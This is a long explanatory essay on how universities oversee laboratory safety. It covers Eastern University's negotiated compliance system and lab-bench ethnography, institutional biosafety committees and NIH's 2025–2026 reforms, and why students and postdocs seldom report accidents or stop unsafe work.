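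The following year he was in line to become a fellow of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, a leading scientific society. Sangji's family objected, and the association decided not to proceed.

On 6 September 2018 a judge ruled that Harran had met all his conditions and dismissed the charges. Chemistry World's *Criminal charges dismissed early against UCLA's Patrick Harran* reported that the dismissal came nine months early and over the prosecutors' objections. Basbug and colleagues call his conduct criminal negligence, but no trial court decided whether he was guilty.

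## How do safety offices get compliance from scientists they cannot command?

After the 2012 settlement, UCLA's safety staff could point to a legal agreement when a professor asked for more time. Most safety offices have no such agreement. They can report a laboratory, but they can't give its PI orders, so they have to persuade people who outrank them. *Governing the gap* (Huising and Silbey, 2011) gives a detailed account of how they do this at Eastern University, where federal inspectors recorded more than 3,000 violations. It draws on six years of fieldwork between 2001 and 2007, when the research team sat in on planning committees, interviewed staff and spent months at a time in laboratories.

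### What Eastern agreed to build

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) inspected Eastern for five days in 1999. Until then the university had a clean environmental record, with no spills, radioactive leaks or toxic emissions. It avoided a trial by negotiating a consent decree, a court-enforceable settlement, which a federal court recorded in June 2001. Eastern admitted no violation but promised to design an EHS management system within five years and make the design public. According to *Why do laws need to be practical?* (Silbey, 2019), such decrees usually demand compliance within a year. The longer deadline gave Eastern time to settle the details with its professors.

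The university limited what it would impose on scientists. Its attorney told Silbey, "We are not going to stop their research," so the safety system would have to get compliance some other way.

For about fifty years, specialists in radiation, chemicals and biological hazards had advised each laboratory directly. A new system made the scientists responsible for compliance and moved the specialists into the background. Each department had or shared an environment, health and safety (EHS) coordinator, who inspected its laboratories twice a year and persuaded people to fix what was wrong. The coordinators had worked in laboratories but were not experts in the hazards. The biology department's coordinator had been a technician at a local hospital. Most of the specialists saw the coordinators as interlopers and ignored them where they could. One said of such initiatives that you "ignore it until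 it goes away". The coordinators reported to department chairs, who paid little attention unless there was an accident or a persistent violation.

### Negotiating the penalties

The decree also required Eastern to set out in writing the consequences for breaking the rules. Silbey and Huising followed the committee that wrote them. Some of the committee's arguments appear in *Constructing Consequences for non-compliance*, excerpts from Silbey and Huising's paper that the American Chemical Society's health and safety division (DCHAS) prepared for a journal club. Academic leaders, the attorney, safety staff, and a group of professors and lab managers spent hundreds of hours negotiating the manual.

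The committee divided incidents into minor, moderately serious and very serious, and argued about how to classify everyday laboratory behaviour. One professor said that nobody wanted anything like police surveillance, since students more or less live in their laboratories. The committee came to think that intent mattered most when someone broke a basic rule they had learned in training.

It was harder to decide who would tell professors that their laboratories were dirty or unsafe. The attorney wanted the PI to be responsible even when assistants did the work, but she didn't want to tell PIs how to meet that responsibility, for example how to keep untrained people out of the room. In the final version, responsibility ran from the PI up through the academic hierarchy and skipped the safety staff. To get the professors' attention, safety staff went from office to office and had each professor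 sign a statement certifying that they had read their list of responsibilities and that the university's record of their laboratory's hazards and personnel was correct. Professors also had to take safety training like everyone else. Auditors later approved the system's design but found that many professors did not know the system well.

Penalties for a moderately serious incident ranged from a warning to a suspension of work until someone had produced or carried out a plan to correct the problem. For a very serious incident, the university could also bar a person from buying regulated materials, freeze the laboratory's funds, close the laboratory or dismiss someone.

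Very few incidents got that far, largely because of the committee's procedure for minor ones. Whoever noticed a minor incident was supposed to talk to the person responsible, who would then do the job properly. Nobody recorded the incident unless it came up in an official inspection, and the laboratories' weekly self-checks were deliberately kept out of the database. A laboratory could therefore repeat the same minor lapse every week without creating a record that would justify a stronger response.

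This suited the scientists, who feared that the system would automatically turn momentary lapses into serious offences. They and their representatives kept adding qualifications to leave room for judgement. When the attorney edited the finished text, mostly for grammar, committee members were so offended that they stopped taking part for a long time. They wanted complete minutes and recorded votes if they were to continue. The attorney worried that the exceptions would "gobble up the rule".

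The small number of serious cases is hard to interpret. People may have corrected most problems on the spot, as the committee intended, or they may just have left no record of them.

### Faults that a professor cannot fix

Many of the recurring inspection findings at Eastern had little to do with anyone's attitude to safety. Inspectors found broken fume hood sashes, eyewash stations that didn't work, missing signs, untagged waste, empty first aid kits and overcrowded benches. A laboratory could order a first aid kit in minutes, but it had to wait for the EHS office to send tags and signs. For hoods and eyewash stations, it depended on the facilities office, which was notoriously behind. Scientists complained that the staff had a "Don't bother me" attitude, and the staff said much the same about the scientists.

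The PIs had a fair grievance, because the system held them accountable for repairs that only another office could make. This also makes uncorrected findings ambiguous, since a hood that is still broken a year later may belong to a professor who ignored the report or to one who has asked for a repair four times. Anyone using inspection records to judge PIs would need to distinguish these cases.

Responsibility for crowding is less clear-cut. Silbey and Huising attribute crowding to research funding that grew faster than laboratory space over about twenty years. PIs cannot add space themselves, but they do hire more students and technicians than there are benches.

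### How the coordinators worked

The coordinators started with checklists they found almost useless. One item was whether laboratories stored chemicals "appropriately when not in use", but the checklist didn't define "appropriately" or "not in use". Scientists wanted definite answers. A city inspector had recently emptied a building until its corridors were clear enough, and such a shutdown can ruin an experiment in progress. One coordinator therefore asked a safety specialist how much of a corridor had to be clear. The specialist couldn't give a number, because he judged each corridor by its building, its occupants and what they did there.

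The coordinators then turned to what Huising and Silbey call relational regulation, which means keeping laboratory work close to the rules through negotiation and working relationships, while accepting that the two will never match perfectly. Huising and Silbey divide it into four practices and illustrate them with the question of what scientists may pour down a laboratory sink.

*Narrating the gap* means sharing accounts of where the rules don't fit the work. An administrator had set up weekly meetings partly so that coordinators could complain about PIs in confidence. Within half an hour of the first meeting, they were trading information instead. They found that they had all been told different things about sinks. A biosafety specialist had told one coordinator to use bleach to sterilise anything to do with animals, and had said that some species' blood could go down the drain but bleach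 could not.

The coordinators then asked anyone who might know something, whatever their job, a practice called *inquiring without constraint*. One coordinator's spouse knew that a 10% bleach solution was enough to decontaminate blood. Laboratories soaked blood for between one and thirty minutes, and after more research the coordinators settled on twenty. They also noticed small sinks inside the fume hoods. Scientists had been pouring chemical waste into them because they believed a treatment system purified it, which one coordinator called "alchemy in the basement". The specialists were reluctant to discuss the plumbing, so another coordinator turned to a contact in the facilities department.

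They worked out where the belief had come from by *integrating pluralistic accounts*, or fitting together what different people had said. One old building had once had a treatment plant, and several buildings from the 1960s had tanks of limestone chips that neutralised acid. Later renovations had removed some tanks and disconnected others. The specialists had taken this into account when they advised each laboratory, but had never explained their reasons. Scientists who moved from a building where pouring had been legal kept doing it elsewhere and taught their students to do the same, so the habit spread to many other buildings.

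The last practice is *crafting pragmatic accommodations*. The coordinators got the university to put a sticker above laboratory sinks listing eleven kinds of substance that could go down the drain. Laboratories had to bottle everything else for a waste contractor, though coordinators could agree to exceptions for laboratories with working treatment equipment. The specialists objected that no single list could be right for every laboratory and that this one would create unnecessary waste. The coordinators more or less agreed, but they thought a cautious list that most people followed would do more good than perfect advice for each laboratory.

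The sticker was a compromise that improved matters, and it took weeks of work on one question. Huising and Silbey think that coordinators can only work like this if they have unscheduled time, supervisors who leave them alone and a credible threat of outside inspection. Even at Eastern, some coordinators never joined in. Senior administrators praised the best ones as talented individuals and did not notice that they relied on each other, so a university that copied the manual could easily miss the cooperation that made the approach work.

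### Which rules do scientists follow when no inspector is there?

Coordinators visit a laboratory a few times a year. *Co-Opting Regulation* (Evans and Silbey, 2021) examines what happens between visits, using a 17-month ethnography of a large university laboratory that studied cancer and blood diseases. Evans shadowed its scientists at the bench, and Evans and Silbey sorted 230 incidents and conversations about safety into 33 recurring practices.

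The law mainly covered harm to people's bodies and the environment. The scientists also worried about ruined experiments and whether they could trust the person at the next bench. They expected everyone to follow the 15 practices that addressed all four concerns every time. These included disposing of needles properly, recording radioactive materials in a logbook and announcing any work with a virus that could infect humans.

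A postdoc found a radioactive spill in an oven he lent to colleagues, and nobody had signed the logbook. He emailed the whole laboratory and threatened to raise it at the next day's meeting. Some people began wearing radiation badges they normally left off. The person responsible admitted it and had to repeat the training. The law requires the logbook so that outsiders can trace radioactive material, but here the scientists used it to police each other.

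They also wrote their own rules. Anyone who wanted to work with the virus had to see one of two experienced postdocs first, and colleagues treated this rule much as they treated the law. For some hazards the regulations gave no useful detail, so people learned techniques. A technician who had to add a toxic solvent to dozens of tubes learned to open and close each one with two fingers while holding the pipette in her other hand, so that little vapour escaped.

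Scientists treated six legally required practices as matters of judgement, and the lab coat is the best example. Experienced scientists wore one only for work they considered especially dangerous, as a signal to the people around them to keep away. Newcomers who wore one all the time got sarcastic remarks, and a standing joke was that lab coats are for when you are cold. One postdoc complained that people put on all the required layers for virus work and then carried tubes of virus across the room to a shared centrifuge, where they could spill. Scientists often cleaned up spills themselves, because calling the EHS office could stop work and would show everybody who had made the mistake.

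Three rules got attention mainly before inspections. Fire regulations required 18 inches of clear space between stored items and the ceiling, and the senior scientist went round with a marked ruler before the inspectors came. The clutter gradually returned afterwards. Even he thought more frequent inspections would help keep the place tidy.

Evans and Silbey conclude that scientists follow a regulation most reliably when it also protects what they care about, and their examples are convincing. But they classified each practice partly by the hazards that the scientists recognised. Someone who has given up wearing a lab coat will probably say that it does little good, so the scientists' view of the hazard may be an excuse for the habit rather than its cause. A new PhD student couldn't tell which precautions were overkill and which her seniors were just too lazy to take, so she generally wore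 her coat. Sheri Sangji was also new to her laboratory, and people around her worked without lab coats.

### Biologists and chemists

Scientists in different fields also care about different things. Eastern's biology and chemistry departments responded differently to the new system, although Silbey had expected them to respond in the same way. The departments occupied neighbouring buildings, handled similar hazards and together produced about 70% of the campus's hazardous waste.

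The biologists regarded safety oversight as an outside demand on their time. At one meeting a professor asked why they didn't tell the regulators they didn't want to comply, and her colleagues laughed, because it hadn't occurred to them that the university could refuse. The chemists said that safety was part of chemistry and that they already handled it better than the people who would be inspecting them. They had set up their own unannounced inspections after the 1990 Laboratory Standard.

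The biologists wanted their coordinator to come from the central administration, because a member of the department's staff would struggle to tell a senior professor that a laboratory was dangerous. The chemists insisted on someone from their own department. Eastern gave every department both an internal coordinator and a partner in the EHS office. The partner was expected to lead in biology, and the internal coordinator in chemistry. Biology's internal coordinator settled in so well that she was handling crises by her second month. Chemistry's first internal coordinator left within three weeks, unhappy at having so little authority.

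The chemists then refused for about six months to use the university's inspection form, although the planners had adapted it from the chemists' own. They eventually accepted two surprise inspections a year, one by their own committee and one with the EHS partner present. The biologists were happy with the standard form and asked for a poster of the ten most important rules. The chemists objected to a poster because they thought people would ignore any rule that wasn't on it.

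Silbey traces the difference between chemistry and biology partly to history. For centuries chemists have built laboratories to carry off fumes, and they send students to companies with strict safety rules. One chemist said the department didn't want DuPont, the chemical company, telling it that its students were badly trained. Molecular biology grew rapidly in the 1970s, and specialists from outside the laboratory took over much of its safety work. Daily organisation also mattered, because PIs in biology could hand safety duties to permanent managers and technicians, whereas chemistry laboratories relied on students and postdocs who soon moved on.

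Once the system was running, inspectors found about the same number of problems in both departments. Silbey argues that both complied because Eastern let each do so in its own way. This is plausible, but there is no comparison case, since neither department had to follow a uniform procedure without concessions. Similar counts could also mean equally poor compliance, and the chemists carried out half of their inspections themselves. Her survey of university safety managers, which drew 177 responses, found that safety practices were better established in laboratories where the chemistry department was heavily involved. That supports involving chemists, but not necessarily letting every department set its own terms.

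### Is negotiated compliance a success or a concession?

The EPA judged the system a success and lifted the decree after its inspectors returned in the seventh year. They accepted that people at Eastern did not follow every rule all the time, but were satisfied that the university now had a way to detect violations and respond. This addressed the original complaint, which was mostly about unclear responsibility. The EPA's decision doesn't show that the laboratories had become safer, and accident figures would hardly help, because Eastern had few accidents to begin with.

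A coordinator who gets a student to label a bottle has removed a hazard even if the professor never hears about it, but working around the professor in this way is arguably a concession. Silbey and Huising found that the university still shielded professors from the consequences of what happened in their laboratories, although they ask whether this buffer might also provide a margin of safety. Evans and Silbey acknowledge that accountability may suffer when professionals decide for themselves which rules matter.

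The value of a compromise depends largely on its effect on the hazard. The sink sticker left out the specialists' finer distinctions, but it erred on the side of keeping waste out of the drains. At UCLA, safety officer Michael Wheatley also reached a friendly compromise with a professor, Patrick Harran, when he agreed to wait until Harran had moved upstairs, but that left people working without lab coats.

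Better records would help tell the two kinds apart. If Eastern had logged minor incidents without punishing anyone for them, it could have seen which laboratories kept repeating the same lapse and whether eminent professors got more leniency than junior ones. The drawback is that scientists might have hidden more in response. A simpler check would be to return unannounced a few weeks after an inspection and see whether the boxes are touching the ceiling again.

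It would also matter whether the coordinators kept their influence once the outside pressure eased. While the decree was in force, everyone at Eastern knew that the EPA was coming back, and the fieldwork ended in 2007, at about the time the agency lifted the decree.

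## Can biosafety committees control the scientists they review?

An institutional biosafety committee (IBC) can intervene earlier than Eastern's coordinators, who bargained with scientists whose work was already under way. Any US institution that does genetic engineering and takes money from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest public funder of biomedical research, has one. A PI there who wants to alter a virus or put a new gene into cells must usually register the experiment with the committee, and in many cases must wait for its approval. The committee can ask for a safer method or a more secure room, or refuse the experiment. But most of its members are usually the PI's colleagues, and much of what they know about the experiment comes from the PI.

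### How review moved to the campus

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA out of one organism and splice it into another, producing recombinant DNA. Some of them worried that a common gut bacterium might carry a gene from a tumour virus. In 1974 they called for a pause on the riskiest experiments, and in February 1975 they agreed on precautions at a conference at Asilomar, California. NIH issued guidelines in June 1976.

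Those guidelines banned a few kinds of experiment and set safeguards for the rest. NIH and its national panel, the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee, made most of the judgements themselves. Each institution also needed a biohazards committee, whose main job was to confirm that a laboratory had suitable rooms and trained staff.

Biologists were soon doing far more of these experiments, and the disasters they had feared did not happen. In 1978 NIH revised the guidelines, gave the local committees their present name, assigned them much of the approval work, and required them to include people from outside the institution. Later revisions exempted most experiments or left them to the local committees. In 2019 NIH ended the national panel's case-by-case review of human gene therapy.

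The guidelines are a condition of NIH funding, so a company that takes no NIH money can ignore them unless a local law or another funder requires it to follow them.

### Five applications in an afternoon

Michigan State University's *Institutional Biosafety Committee Meeting minutes* (2026) give a fair idea of how a committee works. On 13 January 2026, seven of the committee's thirteen members met on Zoom in a 90-minute slot. They approved all five registrations they considered, four with edits.

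A PI begins by filling in a form that describes the genes, the cells or organisms that will receive them, the viruses that will carry them, the people who will do the work, and how those people might be exposed. The first registration on the list was titled "SARS-CoV-2 Infection". The minutes classify the project as risk group 2 at biosafety level 2+ and record that everyone listed had completed their training.

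The risk group describes the organism and ranges from group 1, which doesn't make healthy adults ill, to group 4, which causes serious disease that doctors often can't treat. The biosafety level describes the laboratory, including its ventilation, equipment and working practices, and also runs from 1 to 4. A "+" after level 2 is an informal label for extra precautions. A group 3 organism often needs a level 3 laboratory, but the right level can be higher or lower depending on what the researchers do with the organism.

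The researchers are probably working with pieces of the virus that causes Covid-19, since the minutes list the project under the part of the NIH guidelines that covers putting a pathogen's DNA into harmless hosts. That would explain why the project is at level 2+, when US guidance has generally called for level 3 for growing the live virus. But a neighbour of the university who read only the title and the level could not have worked this out.

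The committee found that the laboratory was using second-generation lentiviral vectors, although its written procedure described third-generation ones. Lentiviral vectors are stripped-down viruses, usually made from HIV, that deliver genes into cells. The third generation divides the viral genes among more pieces of DNA, which makes them less likely to recombine into a virus that can spread. The committee recommended switching to the third generation and told the PI to update the procedure.

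Another PI got a longer list of questions. The application's summary didn't mention viruses, and the committee asked the PI to describe how people might be exposed to them and to PIK3CA, a gene that can promote cancer. The committee also reminded the PI that the hazards were real. It still approved the project at the meeting, subject to the requested edits, at risk group 1 and biosafety level 1. The minutes don't record why level 1 was enough, or whether anyone had to check the PI's answers before the work could start.

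They give no vote counts either. By contrast, VA Greater Los Angeles Healthcare System's *IBC Minutes* (2026) record that nine voting members attended on 11 February, including two community representatives, and that all nine voted to let approvals run for three years. (The minutes also list ten abstentions, which must be an error.) Studies that need screening for possible misuse would still return to the committee every year. Some members had argued that annual applications were pointless because the content rarely changed.

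The committee is supposed to review ongoing projects periodically. It often leaves laboratory visits to a biosafety officer, the institution's specialist in biological hazards. If an accident at biosafety level 2 causes an overt exposure, such as a jab from a contaminated needle, the institution must immediately tell both the committee and NIH. At levels 3 and 4, even a potential exposure needs an immediate report, according to NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy*. The institution has 30 days to report other significant accidents and violations.

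### Where the committee depends on the scientist

Michigan State's committee caught the wrong vector because the form and the written procedure did not match. If both had described the third generation, the members would have had little reason to ask which vector the lab had in its freezer.

The PI's description of the work also goes out of date. Gillum and Vogel (2026) write that much of the danger arises between formal checks, when researchers scale up an experiment, replace a piece of equipment or hand the work to a newcomer. Their white paper, *Repositioning Biosafety From a Compliance Burden to National Strategic Infrastructure*, is based on surveys, workshops and a meeting of biosafety professionals in Arizona. The two students at Texas Tech scaled up from milligrams to grams. A committee that had approved the small batches would not have known about the large one unless somebody told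 it. Three-year approvals make sense if the application is what matters, but they allow more time for the work in the lab to diverge from it.

Committee members have their own reasons to be lenient. A biologist who holds up a colleague's project may need that colleague's support for a promotion, or may have an application of their own before the committee next month. Members can't vote on their own experiments, but no equally clear rule keeps them from voting on those of a colleague in a nearby laboratory. The rules require at least two members from outside the institution, but two would be a small minority on a committee of thirteen. At UNT Health, a Texas university, the "VPR" (presumably the vice president for research) appoints members to three-year terms. An officer with that title would normally also be responsible for increasing the university's research.

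Biosafety staff are in a similar position to the safety officers at UCLA and Eastern. Biosafety staff at the Arizona meeting told Gillum and Vogel that raising a concern could damage their relationships at work and make them look obstructive. They said people in this position may soften, delay or withhold a warning. Nobody has counted how often this happens.

NIH backs the committee's authority, but its strongest sanction is to cut off an institution's funding. That would hurt hundreds of scientists who had done nothing wrong, much as convicting the University of California's Regents would have, so a PI can reasonably doubt that NIH would do it over one unapproved experiment. NIH can more credibly threaten to attach special conditions to a grant, but it can impose either sanction only if it learns of the problem.

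### What outsiders found in the records

The guidelines have long required institutions to give committee minutes to anyone who asks. In 2004 the Sunshine Project, a small watchdog group that campaigned against biological weapons, asked several hundred committees for theirs. Its report, *Mandate for Failure*, described institutions that sent nothing, sent pages with the substance blacked out, or had no minutes because the committee hadn't met.

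The Sunshine Project had a cause to promote, and an institution that ignores a letter may still have a diligent committee. The committees that had not met are harder to excuse. They were registered with NIH, so their institutions had the required oversight on paper.

Edward Hammond, who ran the group, also uncovered the best-known failure to report an accident. In February 2006 a worker at Texas A&M University became infected with *Brucella*, a bacterium that can cause months of fever, after cleaning a chamber in which researchers exposed animals to the airborne bacterium. *Brucella* was a select agent, one of the pathogens and toxins that the US government regulates as potential weapons. The university therefore had to report the infection promptly to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), but it did not do so until April 2007, after Hammond had asked for its records. He then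 found that the university had also not reported blood tests from 2006 showing that three other workers had been exposed to the bacterium that causes Q fever.

The CDC suspended all of Texas A&M's work with select agents at the end of June 2007, and in February 2008 the university agreed to pay $1 million. The select agent rules have the force of law, so the CDC could halt the research directly and the government could seek a fine, neither of which is possible under NIH's guidelines. But the university's own committee didn't reveal the exposures, and the CDC didn't know about them for more than a year.

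Both cases are about twenty years old, and for most of that time it was hard to find out whether committees had improved. The Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative news organisation, noted that staying up to date would have meant requesting records from hundreds of institutions every few months, and that some stonewalled. Hammond was still asking in February 2025, when he complained to NIH that the University of Southern California was ignoring requests for its minutes while it planned experiments with airborne H5N1 bird flu, though this is only his account of the dispute.

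### Why scientists want colleagues to do the reviewing

Michigan State's minutes are good evidence that someone reviewing an experiment has to understand it. In the application that got the long list of questions, the committee recognised two pieces of DNA by name as parts of a second-generation vector system and asked the PI which generation the laboratory was really using. A general safety inspector would probably have missed this. The committee approved all five applications, but not automatically, since it told four of the PIs to correct something.

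Gillum and Vogel argue that local staff know the organism, the room and the people, while federal officials work from standard reports and checklists. These often leave out how researchers carry out a procedure and where they take shortcuts. Several bodies may review the same project and reach conflicting decisions, without clear evidence that this makes anyone safer. Gillum and Vogel also think unclear rules lead people to make choices they can defend on paper, whatever the real hazard.

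Many committees also do more than NIH requires. The NIH guidelines cover recombinant and synthetic DNA and RNA, but the committee at VA Greater Los Angeles oversees hazardous biological materials in general. It is hard to say how common this is. ABSA International, the professional association for biosafety staff, asked NIH to extend its rules to unmodified pathogens partly because gaps may exist, which suggests its members don't think all committees have filled them voluntarily.

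Colleagues' ability to spot errors such as a wrong vector is a strong reason to include them on the committee. It is a weaker reason to let them decide alone, because the PI can still influence them. A committee could include a virologist from another university, who would know as much but risk less by opposing the PI.

### What NIH has changed and what it proposes

NIH first addressed the committees' secrecy. A notice of 28 March 2025, summarised in the University of Maine's *Biosafety* (2025), required institutions to post the approved minutes of every committee meeting held from 1 June 2025, with permitted redactions. From the same date, NIH would publish the names of all committee members. By December, the committee at MRIGlobal (2026), a research organisation, had noted that NIH also wanted the web address of the minutes in its registration system, which makes a missing page easier to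 notice.

Anyone can now repeat most of the Sunshine Project's survey without writing a letter. A committee that never meets will have no minutes to post, and readers can look up whether a member works in the PI's department. But what the public learns still depends on what the committee writes down. Michigan State's entries describe vectors in detail but leave out the reasons for the containment levels.

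NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), published on 19 August, proposes a much larger change, still in draft, that would replace the guidelines with a policy on biohazards of all kinds. Most of this table comes from NIH's comparison of the existing and proposed rules (NIH, 2026).

| | Current guidelines | Draft policy |
|---|---|---|
| Research covered | Recombinant or synthetic DNA and RNA | Laboratory work that may endanger human health and involves natural pathogens, genetically modified organisms, toxins or prions; modified plants drop out |
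| What the institution sends NIH | Registration of its committee, with annual updates | A written assurance of compliance, which NIH must approve, lasting up to four years |
| Who can approve a project | The full committee | One member or a small group for listed lower-risk work; otherwise the full committee |
| Lowering the containment level | NIH approves each case | NIH approves first requests for risk groups 3 and 4; the committee decides for group 2 and for cases that NIH has approved before |
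| Incident reports | Public through freedom of information requests | The institution posts every final report on its website, with redactions |

The wider scope would close a gap. *Brucella* and the Q fever bacterium make people ill without any engineering, but the current guidelines apply to them only when a laboratory alters their genes. However, the Michigan State committee would no longer have to ask a PI about the possible release of genetically modified rice, as it did in January. NIH's *ASM 2nd Meeting Summary* (2026) records that the microbiologists NIH consulted disagreed about this. Some thought reviewing plant research was not a committee's job, while others feared that some of it would escape review altogether.

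Under a broader policy, the committee would still depend on the PI's description. The draft requires the committee to make its own risk assessment and to start afresh at least every three years, but the PI still makes the initial assessment and must submit any later change that may alter the risk. Management of change in a chemistry laboratory has the same weakness. Under the draft, a biosafety officer would periodically inspect laboratories to check that they were keeping to the committee's conditions, which would catch some of what PIs leave out. An institution would have to appoint a biosafety officer only if it worked at level 3 or 4 or with certain organisms that carry gene drives (engineered genes that spread through a wild population). Other institutions could give the duties to another official.

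Participants at a meeting described in NIH's *UMB summary* (2026) said that delegated review, in which a biosafety officer or a few committee members approve some projects, would greatly reduce the burden of the wider scope. That seems right for routine work, such as experiments on well-known cell lines. But delegation could worsen the problem of colleagues reviewing one another, because an eminent PI can pressure one reviewer more easily than a dozen. The draft offers some protection, since a reviewer can refer a project to the full committee, which must be told of every approval and record it in its minutes.

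The draft policy's four-year assurance addresses NIH's clumsy sanctions by letting the agency halt an institution's biological research without cancelling every grant. An institution would need an approved assurance to do any research under the policy, and NIH could restrict or withdraw that approval. The institution would also have to set out who is responsible for what, the point on which Eastern had failed its federal inspection. The draft doesn't mention fines. Withdrawing an assurance would still stop the work of careful laboratories along with the careless one, unless NIH instead restricted it narrowly.

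### Would biosafety staff gain any authority?

ABSA International (2026) wrote to NIH in March, five months before the draft came out, and got much of what it asked for. It wanted rules that covered natural pathogens and toxins, lighter review for familiar low-risk work, and risk-based reporting. It also asked NIH not to require advanced degrees for biosafety officers, and the draft does not require them. ABSA wanted more delegation than the draft allows, suggesting quicker review for standard trials of CAR-T therapy, a cancer treatment that uses engineered immune cells. The draft would probably send many of these trials to the full committee, because the treatment usually relies on genes that insert themselves into the patient's cells.

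ABSA also wanted IBCs to have authority and funding comparable to the committees that protect human subjects and laboratory animals. Several of its members made the same request in surveys, and one wanted committees to have "teeth". NIH's *CSHEMA Summary* (2026) reports that campus safety staff wanted all three committees in the same office. NIH says it wants to strengthen IBCs and make them more consistent with the other two. But the draft sets no minimum budget or staff, doesn't say who should appoint the members, and doesn't protect a biosafety officer who angers an influential professor.

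One ABSA member noticed that almost all the biosafety professionals who spoke to NIH did so for themselves and not for their institutions, and took this as a sign that university leaders weren't interested. Another comment, which nine colleagues liked, proposed that NIH consider an institution's safety record when it awards grants. Because universities depend on grants, this would give them a reason to be careful before an accident as well as after one, but it might also give them a new reason to hide accidents. The comments come from people who would gain influence if NIH took their advice. ABSA's letter and the white paper also overlap, since ABSA's secretary, Joshua Turse, took part in the Arizona meeting.

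NIH's *Biosafety Now Summary* (2026) reports that Biosafety Now, a group outside the profession that campaigns for stricter control of pathogen research, asked for rules that apply to everyone and have the force of law. The draft is binding on all relevant research at any institution with NIH funding, including projects NIH doesn't fund, but it only encourages everyone else to comply. NIH can't use a funding condition to bind those it doesn't fund. A law could bind them, and it could also provide for fines and suspensions like those Texas A&M faced.

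NIH is taking comments on the draft until 19 October 2026. NIH's *Biosafety Modernization Initiative* (2026) schedules the final policy for autumn 2026, which leaves little time for revision. The policy would take effect six months after publication, for both existing and new projects. ABSA had asked for realistic time to prepare, and six months may be short for a university that has never reviewed its work with natural pathogens.

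### Who reports the accident?

Public incident reports might have shortened the silence at Texas A&M, because people are likely to ask questions when an institution posts nothing for years. NIH's *Draft Incident Reporting Template* (2026) asks for lay language where possible, so that people living near a laboratory can understand what happened. Under the draft, institutions would have to report the most serious incidents, such as a suspected infection, to NIH within 24 hours or as soon as they knew of them.

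NIH would require a report of a level 2 exposure only if the person needed treatment specific to the organism, beyond basic first aid. A needle injury treated with anti-HIV drugs would qualify if the experiment itself used HIV. If the drugs were only a precaution in case a blood sample carried the virus, NIH would not need a report unless the person became infected. If the injured researcher washed the wound and went home, the committee would deal with it and post a report. This would spare NIH many trivial cases, as ABSA wanted, but would give a laboratory anxious about reporting a small reason to stop at first aid.

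Publicity may discourage reporting too. Gillum and Vogel found that worry about reputation can lead researchers to withhold information or delay talking to biosafety staff. To address this, NIH has proposed a national centre that would collect confidential reports of near misses and remove identifying details. NIH could not use the reports to punish an institution unless the incident had caused an infection or a release into the environment. Airlines have similar schemes, but their crews can report for themselves, whereas NIH's draft invites reports from institutions.

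Campus safety staff had suggested anonymous reporting to NIH. The draft instead makes PIs responsible for reporting incidents in their own laboratories. A student who jabs a finger would therefore normally first tell the person who pays their stipend and will write their references.

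## Why do students and postdocs seldom stop unsafe work?

The person best placed to prevent a laboratory accident is usually a student or postdoc working nearby. Many industrial sites give every worker stop-work authority, a recognised right to halt an activity they judge unsafe. A graduate student can also speak up, but often has to ask someone senior to stop an experiment the PI wants finished. Speaking up is risky because students and postdocs depend on the PI. They also leave after a few years and take what they have learned with them, which is a separate problem that may remain even if speaking up becomes safer, and vice versa.

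### Depending on the PI

The PI usually controls a student's pay, project, authorship and reference letters. For someone from abroad, losing the position can also mean losing the visa. This dependence can discourage students from stopping unsafe work even if the PI never threatens anyone. A student who halts an experiment loses a week's work, may irritate the supervisor, and gets no credit for preventing an accident. Students may fear a harsher reaction than most PIs would have, but they have no low-risk way to find out.

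A student-run safety group at the University of Minnesota regularly asks people in two departments what would keep them from talking to a lab mate about an unsafe practice. *Semi-Quantitative Indicators of Safety Culture Evolution Through Graduate Researcher Led Initiatives* (Adrahtas, Bresnahan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the most common answer every semester was that they would say something. The main reasons for keeping quiet were seniority and a belief that the practice wasn't too dangerous. In 2018 the group added the option that speaking up hadn't helped in the past, because several people had already typed it in.

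So the usual picture of silent students is too simple, at least about their intentions. But promising on a form to speak up is easier than doing it, and the question was about a lab mate, not the PI. Many people also feel unprepared. *A review and critique of academic lab safety research* (Ménard and Trant, 2020) cites a study in which only 10% of students, postdocs, faculty and staff thought their safety training had prepared them to step in when others behaved unsafely.

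### Leaving after a few years

New students don't know which of the laboratory's habits are dangerous. By the time they learn, they may be a year from finishing, when they most need results and a good reference. Most of the benefit of a safer procedure would also go to students who join the laboratory after them.

Warnings from earlier accidents also get lost. In November 2007, a UCLA graduate student was seriously injured in an accident similar to the fire that fatally burned Sheri Sangji 13 months later. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Serious lab accident at UCLA in 2007 was not reported*, the university never told the state regulator, which eventually fined it $23,900 over the incident. A UCLA official told the Daily Bruin that the people responsible for reporting it had left the university by then. Ménard and Trant count two such unreported accidents in the 14 months before Sangji's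 death, both in other research groups. The university itself kept quiet in these cases, and Sangji, a technician who arrived in October 2008, was unlikely to hear about either.

A written record of incidents would remain after the people who made it had left. *Toward Improved Safety Culture in Academic and Industrial Chemical Laboratories* (Ezenwa, Talpade and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of laboratories at five universities in which only about half the respondents knew of an incident database in their department. The survey received just 31 replies from about 150 laboratories, probably from the more safety-conscious ones, so the true share may be lower.

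Still, turnover can't explain everything. The student injured at Texas Tech had seen the earlier 30-gram mistake himself.

A remedy for one of these problems may not fix the other. Anonymous reporting protects a student who depends on the PI, but it preserves what the student knows only if someone keeps the reports and newcomers read them. A good written procedure preserves the knowledge, but telling a senior postdoc to follow it is no easier.

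### The 2012 survey

The best-known survey of laboratory researchers dates from the summer of 2012. The University of California's Center for Laboratory Safety, founded after Sangji's death, ran it with Nature Publishing Group and BioRAFT, which sells safety-compliance software. They emailed the survey to scientists registered on Nature's website and to research leaders, whom they encouraged to share it with their laboratories. Lab Manager's *UC Center for Lab Safety, BioRAFT, and Nature Publishing Group Launch Survey* (2012) reported tens of thousands of invitations. About 2,400 people answered, so the response rate was probably no higher than one in eight.

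*Safety Survey Reveals Lab Risks*, Scientific American's reprint of Nature's account of the first results, reports that about 86% of respondents thought their laboratories were safe, yet just under half had been hurt at work. Most injuries were minor cuts and needle pricks, but 30% of respondents had seen at least one injury that needed medical attention. More than a quarter of junior researchers had been injured and never told their supervisor. Ménard and Trant similarly found in other studies that 25% to 38% of laboratory staff had been in an accident that their supervisor didn't hear about.

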